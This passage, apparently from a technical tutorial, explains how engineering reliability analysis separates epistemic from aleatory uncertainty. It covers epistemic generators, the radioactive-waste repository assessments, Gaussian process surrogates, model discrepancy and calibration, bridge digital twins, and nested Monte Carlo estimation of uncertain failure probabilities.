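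A modeller needs to apply the independence test to all the varying quantities together, because testing them one at a time can miss epistemic uncertainty about how they are related. Suppose an engineer knows the distribution of the wind load on each of two spans but not how strongly the loads are correlated. Each load passes the test for a purely aleatory quantity, but the pair fails because the probability that both loads are high in the same year depends on the unknown correlation.

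These definitions classify every quantity once $\mathcal{E}$ is specified, but they don't determine $\mathcal{E}$. Agrell and colleagues assume that the modeller has identified it, so its contents depend on how the modeller sorted the quantities into epistemic and aleatory.

### The epistemic generator

A variable generates $\mathcal{E}$ if the events about its value are exactly the events in $\mathcal{E}$. Agrell and colleagues call such a variable the epistemic generator and interpret it as a signal that would reveal all epistemic information. In the coin example, $\theta$ is a generator, and so is a label "1" or "2" on the coins. Similarly, if an engineer knows a pipe's original wall thickness, the depth of metal lost and the thickness left generate the same events. If there were a third coin with a chance of 0.9, a variable that recorded only "fair" or "not fair" would not be a generator,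 because it would not separate the 0.9 coin from the 0.99 one.

Let $X$ stand for all the quantities in a model together. With a generator $\theta$, their joint distribution splits as the coin's did:

$$P(X, \theta) = P(X \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The definition of conditional probability allows the joint distribution to be factorised with any variable in place of $\theta$. For the coin, $P(\theta \mid Y)\,P(Y)$ is also correct, but $P(Y)$ mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Conditioning on the generator $\theta$ separates them because no epistemic uncertainty remains once its value is known. $P(X \mid \theta)$ is purely aleatory and $P(\theta)$ is purely epistemic, so epistemic updating can revise $P(\theta)$ without changing $P(X \mid \theta)$.

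A generator exists whenever the probability space is "standard". Ignoring events of probability zero, this means that the space is equivalent to an interval with its ordinary length, a finite or countable list of outcomes, or a combination of the two. In such a space, the answers to a countable list of yes-or-no questions determine whether each epistemic event occurs, again ignoring events of probability zero. Writing those answers as the digits of a decimal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives a single number that is a generator.

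The condition is mild, and models built from finitely many numbers, infinite sequences of numbers or continuous random curves all satisfy it. A model fails it if it draws an independent random number for every instant of continuous time, because no countable list of questions could cover all the instants. The long decimal is impractical for calculation, but because it exists, an engineer can reason about $\theta$ as if it were one parameter, however many unknowns it contains.

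### Building the space from two parts

Many analysts build one space for the varying quantities and another for the fixed unknowns, then combine them into a product space. An outcome in this product space is a pair $(a, e)$, where $a$ gives the values of the varying quantities and $e$ gives the values of the fixed unknowns. The epistemic events are those that restrict only $e$.

In the 1996 analysis of the New Mexico repository, the first space contains the possible histories. Each history specifies the number of boreholes, when and where each one is drilled, whether it hits pressurised brine, how the drillers plug it, what kind of waste it passes through, and when mining takes place. The second space contains the possible values of the unknown inputs, such as how readily radioactive elements dissolve in brine. A set of computer models estimates how much radioactivity escapes for each combination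 of a history and a set of input values.

For any one set of inputs, the histories produce a curve showing the probability that the release exceeds each possible size. US rules required a chance below 1 in 10 of exceeding the release limits and below 1 in 1,000 of exceeding ten times the limits. Because the inputs are uncertain, the second space produces a family of curves, much like Kaplan and Garrick's. The notation also clarifies the word "scenario", which Helton and colleagues note can refer to events in the first space, the second or the product. "A borehole hits brine" and "the waste dissolves easily" could both be scenarios, but only the claim about the waste is already true or false.

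In that analysis, all the unknown inputs belonged to the release models, and none affected the probabilities of the histories. The two spaces were therefore independent, so the probability of a combined event was the product of the separate probabilities. If the analysts had also treated the drilling rate as unknown, the spaces would not have been independent.

It did not hold for a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in performance assessment* (Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry, 2011) describes a 2008 analysis with 392 unknown inputs, some of which determine how likely the histories are. One of these is the rate at which volcanic events cut through the repository, which ranges from zero to $7.76 \times 10^{-7}$ a year. If such events strike at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a million years is zero at the lowest rate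 and about 54% at the highest. The number of volcanic events is therefore not purely aleatory in Agrell and colleagues' sense, although it describes future events. Helton and colleagues allow for this by letting the probability density of the histories depend on the unknown inputs, so each set of input values has its own version of the first space.

*Conceptual structure of performance assessments for the geologic disposal of radioactive waste* (Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry) presents the same three components (two probability spaces and a function that predicts consequences) as a general structure for complex engineered facilities. For ordinary models, this structure can express the same things as a single space with a marked sub-collection. If the histories depend on the unknowns, the modeller can restore independence as in the coin example, by writing each history as a function of the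 unknowns and independent noise.

The choice is therefore mostly a matter of convenience. Using two spaces makes it clear where each input belongs and matches the way analysts run simulations. The sub-collection is easier when a joint model already exists, because the modeller can mark the epistemic events without first separating out the noise. The Yucca Mountain analysts specified distributions for the individual inputs and used two spaces to organize their reasoning, without writing either space down.

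### When the unknown is a whole function

Suppose an engineer has a program that calculates the peak stress $f(x)$ in a girder at any wind speed $x$. Each run takes two days, so the engineer can do only a dozen. The stress at every other speed is fixed but unknown, even though the engineer has all the facts about the bridge needed to calculate it.

Engineers often replace such a program with a surrogate, a fast model fitted to the few runs they have. A popular choice is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. At any finite list of wind speeds, the values of the random curve $\hat f$ have a joint normal distribution, so the surrogate gives a best guess and a measure of uncertainty at wind speeds between those of the runs.

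The epistemic events are now statements about the curve, such as "the stress at 30 metres per second is above 200 megapascals" or "the curve never passes 300 megapascals". The stress at 30 metres per second, $\hat f(30)$, is purely epistemic, because another run would reveal it. Next year's highest wind speed, $X$, is purely aleatory if its distribution is known. The stress that this wind will cause, $\hat f(X)$, is mixed, because it depends on both the wind speed and the height of the curve at that speed.

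If every possible curve were a straight line, $\hat f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2 x$, the pair $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ would be a generator and two runs would settle it. A Gaussian process usually needs an infinite list. Under suitable conditions, a result known as the Karhunen–Loève theorem allows us to write

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \theta_i\,\phi_i(x),$$

where the $\phi_i$ are known functions and the $\theta_i$ are random coefficients. The whole list of coefficients then serves as the generator. Another set of functions would give different coefficients for the same curve, but the statements one can make about the curve would not change. This is the main advantage of starting with $\mathcal{E}$. The engineer can say what is unknown, namely the curve, without tying that statement to the way somebody built the surrogate. For the two coins, by contrast, $\mathcal{E}$ adds little to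 what $\theta$ already provides.

Real models often contain several functions that are slow to compute. In *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, Agrell and Dahl (2020) consider structures whose failure depends on the outputs of two such functions, for example one for load and one for capacity. They put both surrogates in one epistemic space, so that what an engineer learns about one function can change what they believe about the other, and pair it with a space for the varying inputs. Each function often depends on only a few of the model's inputs, so separate surrogates can need fewer runs than one surrogate for the whole structure. An engineer can also reuse a load surrogate for a different structure.

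### The failure probability as a random variable

Reliability engineers describe failure with a function $g$ that is positive while a structure holds and zero or negative when it fails. For the footbridge, $g$ is the girder's strength minus the wind load. Let $F$ be the event that the bridge fails, and let $\mathbf{1}_F$ equal 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The expectation of $\mathbf{1}_F$ is the overall failure probability, $P(F)$. Agrell and Dahl define the uncertain failure probability as a conditional expectation given the epistemic events:

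$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_F \mid \mathcal{E}].$$

This is a random variable. To find it in a small space, we group the outcomes that share the same values of the fixed unknowns and average $\mathbf{1}_F$ within each group. Suppose the coin stands for a component and tails means that it fails. Then $\alpha$ is 0.5 for both outcomes with the first coin and 0.01 for both outcomes with the second. Although $\alpha$ describes chance, uncertainty about its value is purely epistemic, because anyone who knew which coin it was would know $\alpha$.

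In a general space, $\alpha$ has to satisfy two conditions. It must be measurable with respect to $\mathcal{E}$, and over every epistemic event its average must equal the average of $\mathbf{1}_F$. Since the certain event is an epistemic event, the mean of $\alpha$ has to be the overall failure probability. When $\theta$ has a finite list of values, the sum shows this directly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha] = \sum_\theta P(F \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) = \sum_\theta P(F, \theta) = P(F).$$

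For the component, the mean is 0.255, the predictive probability of tails.

The mean failure probability can be very different from a typical value. In the earlier footbridge example, the strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the yearly highest load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. If we treat the load's distribution as known, each possible strength has its own yearly failure probability.

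| Strength of the girder | Failure probability in one year |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 3 in 100 trillion |
| 40 | About 3 in 10 million |
| 30 | About 0.6% |
| 20 | 50% |

The failure probability averaged over all possible strengths is still 0.27%, but there is only about a 3% chance that this bridge's failure probability is above that average. Nearly all of the 0.27% comes from the small possibility that the girder is very weak.

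The Yucca Mountain analysis uses the same construction with radiation dose in place of failure. For each set of unknown inputs, Helton and colleagues average the yearly dose to a hypothetical, highly exposed person over the possible histories. This expected dose is uncertain because the inputs are, so they then take its mean or median over the inputs. For the period after the first 10,000 years, the regulator first proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year on the median, then adopted a limit of 100 millirem on the mean. The analysts had expected that the rule might change and designed their calculation to produce both. For the footbridge, the mean failure probability is 0.27%, while the median is about 3 in 100 trillion.

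### Assumptions that are not events

Every epistemic event has an opposite that is also an epistemic event. If the modeller can ask how likely the average wind load is to be above 20, they can also ask how likely it is to be 20 or less. The assumption that the yearly departure $D$ follows a normal distribution has no such opposite in the footbridge model. An outcome in that model consists of a strength, an average load and a departure, and no set of these outcomes corresponds to "$D$ is not normally distributed". That phrase also doesn't specify which distribution $D$ has instead, so the modeller can't calculate the probability of failure given that it is true.

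Agrell and colleagues call such choices structural assumptions. They write $M$ for the whole set and $P_M$ for the probability measure it defines. An engineer can be quite unsure about $M$, but none of that doubt appears in $\mathcal{E}$ or in the spread of $\alpha$.

The omission can be large. The Gumbel distribution, a common choice for yearly maximum loads, has a heavier upper tail than the normal. With the same mean of 20 and standard deviation of 4, the Gumbel gives a girder of strength 40 a yearly failure probability of about 9 in 10,000. The normal gives about 3 in 10 million, which is about 3,000 times smaller.

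The engineer can bring this doubt into the space by naming the alternatives. Suppose we add an unknown $m$, which is either "normal" or "Gumbel", and give each a probability of one half. "Not normal" now means "Gumbel", and it is an ordinary epistemic event. For a girder of strength 40, $\alpha$ takes one of the two values above, with a mean of about 4.6 in 10,000. The new model still assumes that one of these two distributions is right, and that assumption is structural. Adding a third distribution would widen the assumption without removing it. In the coin example, the restriction to chances of 0.5 and 0.99 is also structural. $\Omega$ contains no outcome with a coin of chance 0.7, so the model excludes such a coin rather than giving it a low probability.

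Some structural assumptions are deliberate simplifications. In their pipeline model, Agrell and colleagues treat the average gap between calculated and true capacity as unknown but fix the gap's spread, so no laboratory test can revise that spread within the model. They recommend stating $M$ openly so that decision makers can judge how far to trust the model and how cautiously to use it.

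## What observations can and cannot update

When data arrive, epistemic updating revises the distribution of $\theta$ but keeps $P(X \mid \theta)$ as the modeller wrote it. For data $D$, Agrell and colleagues define the new joint distribution as

$$P_{\text{new}}(X, \theta) = P(X \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D).$$

Ordinary conditioning gives a different result:

$$P(X, \theta \mid D) = P(X \mid \theta, D)\,P(\theta \mid D).$$

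Both formulas treat $\theta$ the same way. Ordinary conditioning also uses the data to revise $X$ directly, so an outcome already observed becomes certain.

### The next toss and the toss already made

If the mystery coin comes up heads, the probability that it is the 0.99 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.664, as before, whichever formula we use. But the formulas give different probabilities for the result of the toss, shown here after rounding.

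| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic updating, coin with chance 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Epistemic updating, coin with chance 0.99 | 0.658 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary conditioning, coin with chance 0.5 | 0.336 | 0 |
| Ordinary conditioning, coin with chance 0.99 | 0.664 | 0 |

Once we have watched the coin land heads, ordinary conditioning correctly gives that toss a probability of 1 of being heads, while epistemic updating is right for a fresh toss of the same coin and raises its chance of heads from 0.745 to 0.826. If the coin had landed tails, the probability that it was the one with a 0.99 chance of heads would have dropped to 0.020, and the chance of heads on the next toss would have dropped to 0.510.

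The choice is less obvious when the observation is imperfect. Suppose a friend peeks at the covered coin and reports the result correctly nine times out of ten, whichever way it landed. If the friend reports heads, the chance that this toss is a head becomes 0.963, but the chance of a head on the next toss is only 0.814. Similarly, a rough reading of the highest wave in last night's storm bears directly on whether that wave damaged a platform, but it affects predictions of next winter's waves only by changing our estimate of the wave climate.

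Epistemic updating is really a shortcut. We could put both tosses, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, into the model and condition on the first in the ordinary way:

$$P(Y_2 \mid Y_1) = \sum_\theta P(Y_2 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid Y_1).$$

The answer is the same, but it depends on the tosses being independent once we know the coin's bias. Earthquakes that trigger aftershocks break that condition unless the model includes recent earthquake history as an explanatory variable.

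How data are collected also affects which unknowns they can update. Agrell and colleagues record each observation with a description of the conditions in which it was made. If an engineer drives lorries of chosen weights across a bridge and measures how far it bends, the results help to estimate the bridge's stiffness. They contain no information about the weights of ordinary traffic, because the engineer picked the weights. Measurements of passing lorries could update both the stiffness and the traffic weights. In the pipeline model, inspections update the defect depth and laboratory tests update the average gap between calculated and true capacity.

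### How much variance data can remove

Score a head as 1 and a tail as 0. The variance of the toss is $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}[Y]^2$, and for a known coin the same definition rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2 \mid \theta] = \operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \theta) + \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]^2.$$

Now average both sides over the coins and subtract $\mathbb{E}[Y]^2$. The average of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]$ is $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, so the last term turns into a variance, and the result is the law of total variance:

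$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \theta)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]).$$

The first term on the right is the average variance within a coin. A fair coin has a variance of 0.25 and the 0.99 coin has 0.0099, so their average is 0.130. The second term is the variance between coins. Each coin's chance of heads is 0.245 from the mean of 0.745, so this variance is 0.245², or 0.060. The two terms add up to 0.190, the variance of a single toss with a 0.745 chance of heads (0.745 × 0.255).

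The 0.060 is the average amount by which the variance will fall once we identify the coin. If the coin turns out to be the 0.99 one, the variance falls from 0.190 to about 0.010. If it turns out to be fair, the variance rises to 0.25, and the bettor is less sure of the next toss even though he knows more about the coin. The two results average 0.130, which is 0.060 below the original variance.

The same law applies to observing a single toss. The variance of the next toss is 0.144 after a head and 0.250 after a tail, which averages to 0.171 when weighted by the probability of each result. Observing one toss therefore reduces the variance by 0.019 on average, about a third of the reduction from identifying the coin.

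Data can even increase the epistemic part of the variance. After five heads in a row, the probability of the 0.99 coin is 0.968 and the variance between coins is down to 0.007. If a tail follows, the probability drops to 0.378 and the variance rises to 0.056. It seems right that a surprising result should make a nearly certain bettor less certain.

Some common engineering models can't react like this. Suppose that $\mu$ is an unknown average with a normal prior of variance $s_0^2$, and that each reading scatters around it with a known variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ independent readings, the posterior variance of $\mu$ is

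$$\left(\frac{1}{s_0^2} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

The formula depends on the number of readings but not their values, so the variance shrinks after every new reading, however strange. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its model of fatigue damage, which assumes that $\mu$ doesn't change. If the structure changed unexpectedly, it would produce odd readings, but the variance would still shrink. The paper suggests giving recent readings more weight or increasing the uncertainty after anomalous ones. It also warns that successive stress cycles resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the posterior too narrow.

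### When data can't separate the two kinds

A modeller can write down two separate sources of variation and still have data that reveal only their sum. Suppose a steelworks makes girders whose strengths vary around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma_b^2$. A gauge estimates each girder's strength without breaking it and makes an independent error with variance $\sigma_e^2$. With one reading per girder, and both distributions normal, the readings follow

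$$Z_i \sim N(\mu,\ \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2).$$

However many girders the engineer measures, the readings show only the total variance, $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$. If the total is 125, the variance between girders, $\sigma_b^2$, may be 100 and the variance of the gauge error, $\sigma_e^2$, may be 25, or the other way round. Both cases fit the data equally well, so only the prior can favour one, and the two variances are not identifiable from these data.

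The ambiguity matters because a weak girder can break, whereas a low reading on a sound girder does no harm. In the earlier footbridge example, the girders have a mean strength of 50, and the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The probability that a new girder fails is 0.27% if the variance between girders is 100, and about 1.4 in a million if it is 25.

A second reading of each girder separates the two sources of variance. The girder's strength cancels out of the difference between its two readings, so that difference has a variance of $2\sigma_e^2$. Both readings include the same girder strength, so their covariance is $\sigma_b^2$. If the differences have a variance of 50, gauge error accounts for 25 of the original variance of 125, and variation between girders accounts for the remaining 100.

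This works only if the gauge makes a fresh error each time. An offset common to every reading shifts the estimate of $\mu$, and repeating the readings won't reveal it. If a rough surface distorts every reading on one girder, the error looks like a real difference in strength between girders. A test that breaks the girder can't be repeated, so the engineer needs to estimate the size of the error another way, for instance from reference pieces of known strength.

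The natural way to use repeated readings is a hierarchical model, which gives each unit its own parameter and treats those parameters as draws from a common distribution. For girder strengths $R_i$ and readings $Z_i$, now including any repeats, it is

$$P(\mu, \sigma_b, \sigma_e)\ \prod_i P(R_i \mid \mu, \sigma_b)\,P(Z_i \mid R_i, \sigma_e).$$

The steelworks' mean and spread and the strengths of existing girders are all fixed unknowns. Jia, Hou and Papadimitriou (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Quantification and Reliability Updating using Data*, use this structure for engineering systems tested under differing conditions. They warn against pooling all the datasets as if one set of parameter values had produced them. With one reading from each of 100 girders and a total variance of 125, a pooled model would estimate a single common strength with a standard deviation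 of about 1.1, even though the girders' actual strengths would still vary with a standard deviation of 10. In a hierarchical model, more data narrow the estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma_b$ without understating the variation between girders.

The hierarchical model also gives different failure probabilities for an installed girder and a future one. If the engineer has learned that $\mu$ is 50, $\sigma_b^2$ is 100 and $\sigma_e^2$ is 25, and an installed girder gives a single reading of 40, its strength has a posterior mean of 42, a fifth of the way from the reading to $\mu$, and a posterior variance of 20. The probability that it fails under the load is about 0.012%, over 20 times lower than the 0.27% for an unmeasured girder. The reading lowers the girder's expected strength from 50 to 42, but it also makes a strength near 20 very unlikely, and most of the failure risk came from strengths that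 low.

The review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) finds that few reliability analyses use hierarchical models to include both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty.

### When the model itself is wrong

Epistemic updating can only redistribute probability among the values of $\theta$ that the model contains. Suppose the coin on the table really has a 0.7 chance of heads, while the bettor's model still allows only 0.5 and 0.99. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the odds against the 0.99 coin are about $10^{30}$ to one. The bettor is then practically certain, but mistaken, that the coin is fair, and more tosses would only strengthen that belief.

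Physical models have the same problem in a less obvious form, because they all simplify. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dealt with it by adding a term for the model's own error. In its simplest form, their model of a measurement $z_i$ taken at a setting $x_i$ is

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the computer model's output and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error. The function $\delta$ is the model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the model's output at the best value of $\theta$. The best value is the true one for a physical quantity such as stiffness, and the one that fits best for a tuning parameter with no physical meaning. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated $\delta$ as an unknown curve with a Gaussian process prior, so its shape is part of the epistemic uncertainty.

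Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested this idea on an imaginary "simple machine" that turns effort $x$ into work. The model is a straight line, $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency before losses, and its true value is 0.65. In reality, friction wastes more of the effort as the machine works harder, so the work done is

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}.$$

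O'Hagan's talk on the example, *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015), shows the effect of ignoring the discrepancy and fitting the straight line directly. The table gives the posterior mean of $\beta$, with its standard deviation in brackets, for measurements spread over three ranges of effort.

| Number of measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
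| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Infinitely many | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle range, the true value lies about three posterior standard deviations away after 11 measurements and more than six after 91. With unlimited data, the posterior would converge to 0.565 with no remaining uncertainty. The limits also differ between columns, even though the machine is the same, because the slope of the fitted straight line depends on which part of the curve the data cover. Only one estimate, 0.656, is close to the true value, and that is by chance.

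O'Hagan's second example is an object that warms in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. Its true initial heating rate is 10. A fit to 91 measurements over the widest time range gives an estimate of 12.77 with a standard deviation of 0.19.

Adding a discrepancy term to the simple machine makes the posterior for $\beta$ much wider, and more data no longer make the posterior worse, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. More data improve predictions at an effort of 1.5, which is inside the measured range of 0 to 4, but not at an effort of 6, because there are no measurements there to constrain the discrepancy.

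The reason is another failure of identifiability. Even if unlimited data gave us the exact curve $\zeta(x)$ within the measured range, any value of $\beta$ would match it perfectly if we set $\delta(x) = \zeta(x) - \beta x$. At an effort of 4, the machine does about 2.17 units of work, which could be 2.60 from the model minus 0.43 of discrepancy, or 2.00 from the model plus 0.17. The data determine only the sum, so the split depends on the prior. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that the prior for the discrepancy can therefore influence the estimated parameters however much data we collect.

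Repeated measurements help less here than they did with the girders. They can separate $\varepsilon$ from the other terms, since the model's output and its discrepancy are the same each time at the same setting. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for a surrogate-modelling package, gives a spot-welding example with ten repeats at each of 12 settings. That should be enough to estimate the measurement error and the typical size of the discrepancy together. But repeats can't separate $\eta$ from $\delta$.

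Knowing something about the physics of the error does help. The machine loses nothing to friction when idle and little when it barely moves, so Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan required $\delta$ and its slope to be zero at $x = 0$. They also required $\delta$ to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. With realistic assumptions of this kind, the analysis recovers the true efficiency. Much of the improvement comes from the condition on the slope at the origin. The true slope there is $\beta + \delta'(0)$, so once $\delta'(0)$ is zero, measurements at low effort directly inform $\beta$.

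A more general remedy, $L_2$ calibration, defines the right parameter as the one that brings the model's curve closest to reality, in squared distance over the chosen range. Data can then identify this value, but Li and Xiong (2026) point out in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that it need not be the physical one. For the simple machine over efforts of 0.1 to 4, it is the 0.565 in the table.

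Li and Xiong instead require the modeller to specify the average discrepancy at the true parameter over chosen parts of the input range, with zero as the default. They combine this with a flexible description of how the discrepancy changes as the parameter moves away from the truth. For mirrors used in chip-making machines, their method was much better than existing methods at predicting behaviour at temperatures far above those in the data. The default still needs care, because the estimate depends on the range over which it is applied. Assuming that the simple machine's discrepancy averages zero over efforts from 0 to 4 would give an efficiency of about 0.57, while assuming it only for efforts from 0 to 0.5, where friction matters little, would give about 0.64. The parameter is identifiable under either assumption, so choosing the better one requires an understanding of the machine.

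Machine learning makes the problem more pressing, because a neural network can serve as a very flexible $\delta$. In *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder*, Koune and Cicirello (2025) warn that such a network can override the physical model, and the physical parameters then lose their meaning. They add a training penalty to discourage this and have tested the method on simulated structures.

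### Two real bridges

*High-Fidelity Numerical Modeling for the Mechanical Characterization of a Full-Scale Test Bridge* (2026) describes how engineers used Bayesian updating to infer the settlement of a real bridge's supports from the forces measured there. They gave the settlements independent prior distributions, and because the forces depend linearly on the settlements, they could calculate the posterior with a formula. Lowering every support by the same amount changes none of the forces, so even perfect force readings carry no information about that shared movement. An engineer who needs to know it has to survey the levels.

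The Nibelungen bridge in Worms, Germany, is a harder test because its model is deliberately crude and the record is long. In *Embedding model-form uncertainty in probabilistic calibration of digital twins for bridges*, Andrés Arcones, Weiser and colleagues (2026) calibrated a two-dimensional model of heat flow through the bridge against June 2024 data from four temperature sensors in the concrete. They checked its predictions over the period from July 2023 to August 2025. They calculated single best-fitting values instead of a full posterior, but the obstacles are the same as in Bayesian updating.

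Each sensor supplied 1,409 half-hourly readings for the calibration, but the model's errors hardly changed from one half-hour to the next. The researchers therefore estimate that the readings were equivalent to only 9 to 77 independent ones, depending on the sensor and the model. An analysis that treated them all as independent would understate the uncertainty in the fitted parameters by a factor of about 4 to 12.

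Discrepancy also looked like noise. When the researchers used the model without correcting its heat exchange and attributed every remaining error to noise, the sensor near the road surface appeared to have a noise level of 1.25 °C. Shahmoradi argues that people often mistake a model's inadequacy for aleatory uncertainty because the two can affect an analysis identically. Here they can be told apart because the manufacturer puts the sensors' measurement uncertainty below 0.1 °C, so most of the 1.25 °C must come from the model.

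To deal with the discrepancy, Andrés Arcones and colleagues let two of the model's heat-exchange factors follow probability distributions instead of taking single values. The spread of each factor carries through the heat equations and widens the prediction wherever the temperature is sensitive to that factor. They used the law of total variance to divide the predictive variance into the part due to these factors and the remaining noise. With the factors allowed to vary, the noise estimated for the sensor near the road surface fell to 0.28 °C.

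The factors no longer have much physical meaning. The one for the sides and underside of the bridge has a median of 1.7 but a mean of 21, which is implausible for a real rate of heat exchange. The researchers treat it as absorbing the model's errors, and they decline to call the resulting variance either epistemic or aleatory. More June temperature data wouldn't make the variance vanish, but a better model would reduce it, so it is epistemic by the definitions used here.

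The model was calibrated on June readings, and its ranges were much less reliable in winter. Near the road surface, ranges meant to contain 90% of the readings did so in June but contained only 2% in winter. The uncorrected model had been a steady 0.7 °C too cool there in June, so the calibration made the modelled deck warmer. That correction applied all year, and in winter the model ran 2.0 °C too warm. At the other three sensors, the error had already varied during June, so the fitted spread was wide enough to cover much of the seasonal change. The ranges there still contained 72% of the winter readings, compared with the 34% they would have contained with single values for the heat-exchange factors. The researchers conclude that the calibration needs data from several seasons, or factors that change with the time of year.

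## Computing a failure probability that is itself uncertain

After updating the distribution of the fixed unknowns, the modeller can calculate the distribution of the failure probability, $\alpha$. This is easy for the two coins, where $\alpha$ has only two possible values. For a bridge or a reactor, engineers usually have to estimate the distribution by simulation.

### Nested Monte Carlo

The standard method is nested Monte Carlo, which simulates the fixed unknowns in an outer loop and the varying quantities in an inner loop:

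1. Draw a value of $\theta$ from its current distribution.
2. Keep that value, draw the varying quantities $M$ times from $P(X \mid \theta)$, and run the model each time.
3. Record the fraction of the $M$ runs that end in failure. This fraction estimates $\alpha$ for this $\theta$.
4. Return to step 1 until there are $N$ such fractions.

The $N$ fractions approximate the distribution of $\alpha$, and their average estimates the overall failure probability.

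In the coin example, the outer loop picks a coin and the inner loop tosses it $M$ times. If $M$ is only 10, the fair coin will often give three or seven tails instead of five, and this sampling noise adds to the spread of the results. The variance of the fractions is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\alpha) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)]}{M} = 0.060 + \frac{0.130}{M}.$$

With 10 tosses per coin, the estimated variance between coins is 0.073, about a fifth more than the true variance. Too few inner runs therefore make the epistemic uncertainty look larger than it is.

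The method needs $N \times M$ runs, and $M$ must be large when failures are rare. If $\alpha$ is 0.00267, then 1,000 inner runs produce fewer than three failures on average, and estimating $\alpha$ to within about 10% takes about 37,000 runs. With 1,000 outer draws, the total is about 37 million runs. The stress program described earlier takes two days per run, so it would need about 200,000 years.

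*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) works out how best to divide a fixed budget of $T = NM$ runs when the engineer wants a nonlinear function of the inner averages. For a smooth function, such as the square of $\alpha$, $N$ should grow in proportion to $M^2$, and the mean squared error then shrinks like $T^{-2/3}$. For a function with a kink, such as the amount by which $\alpha$ exceeds a safety limit, $N$ should grow in proportion to $M$, and this error shrinks only like $T^{-1/2}$. In ordinary Monte Carlo it shrinks like $T^{-1}$. Halving the root mean squared error therefore takes 4 times as many runs in ordinary Monte Carlo, 8 times in the smooth nested case and 16 times in the kinked one.

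### Doing it in one loop

An engineer who wants only the average failure probability doesn't need an inner loop and can draw a new $\theta$ for every run. *Reliability analysis for non-deterministic limit-states using stochastic emulators* (2024) shows that this gives an estimate with lower variance for the same number of runs. Suppose we have two coins with different chances of tails, and we can make 10,000 tosses. If we pick a coin at random 100 times and toss it 100 times after each pick, the estimated average chance of tails has a standard error of 0.025, mostly because we may pick one coin more often than the other. If we pick again before every toss, the standard error is 0.0044.

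Nannapaneni and Mahadevan (2016) also use a single loop in *Reliability analysis under epistemic uncertainty*. They write each varying input as a function of $\theta$ and a uniform random number $U$, as in the simulated coin toss, so the simulation can draw $U$ and $\theta$ together. A plain average over the pairs gives the overall failure probability but doesn't show how $\alpha$ varies with $\theta$.

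To recover that variation cheaply, the engineer can reuse one set of runs. Suppose $\theta$ affects only the distribution of the inputs and not the physical model. The engineer runs the model $M$ times at a reference value $\theta_0$ and then reweights the results for every other value:

$$\hat\alpha(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}_F(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j \mid \theta)}{p(x_j \mid \theta_0)}.$$

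Here $p$ is the probability density of the inputs. If girder strengths have a standard deviation of 10, a strength of 30 is about 2.4 times as likely when their mean is 45 as when it is 50. A failed run with that strength therefore counts about 2.4 times as much in the estimate for a mean of 45 as in the estimate for a mean of 50. Reusing runs this way means the model runs only $M$ times instead of $N \times M$. But *Sample Recycling Method* (2021), which applies the idea to financial portfolios, finds that it tends to converge more slowly than the standard nested method for the same numbers of inner and outer draws. All the estimates share the same random numbers, so their errors don't average out.

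In *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2025) survey such shortcuts and warn that one method based on changing the probability measure loses accuracy when the input distributions vary widely. Their own method gives the fixed unknowns a temporary distribution, calculates the joint density of the response and the unknowns in one pass, and divides by the temporary density to get the distribution of the response for each value of the unknowns. They demonstrate it on simulated systems, including a car's crash box, which crumples to absorb an impact, and a structure in an earthquake.

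A single loop can also help identify which uncertain input distributions matter most. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022) compared a single loop with a double loop, allowing each 1,026 runs. The double loop had to divide its runs among 27 combinations of input distributions, 38 for each, while the single loop used the same 1,026 runs for every combination. Over 200 repetitions, the double-loop estimates were much more variable and more biased.

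### A load and capacity example

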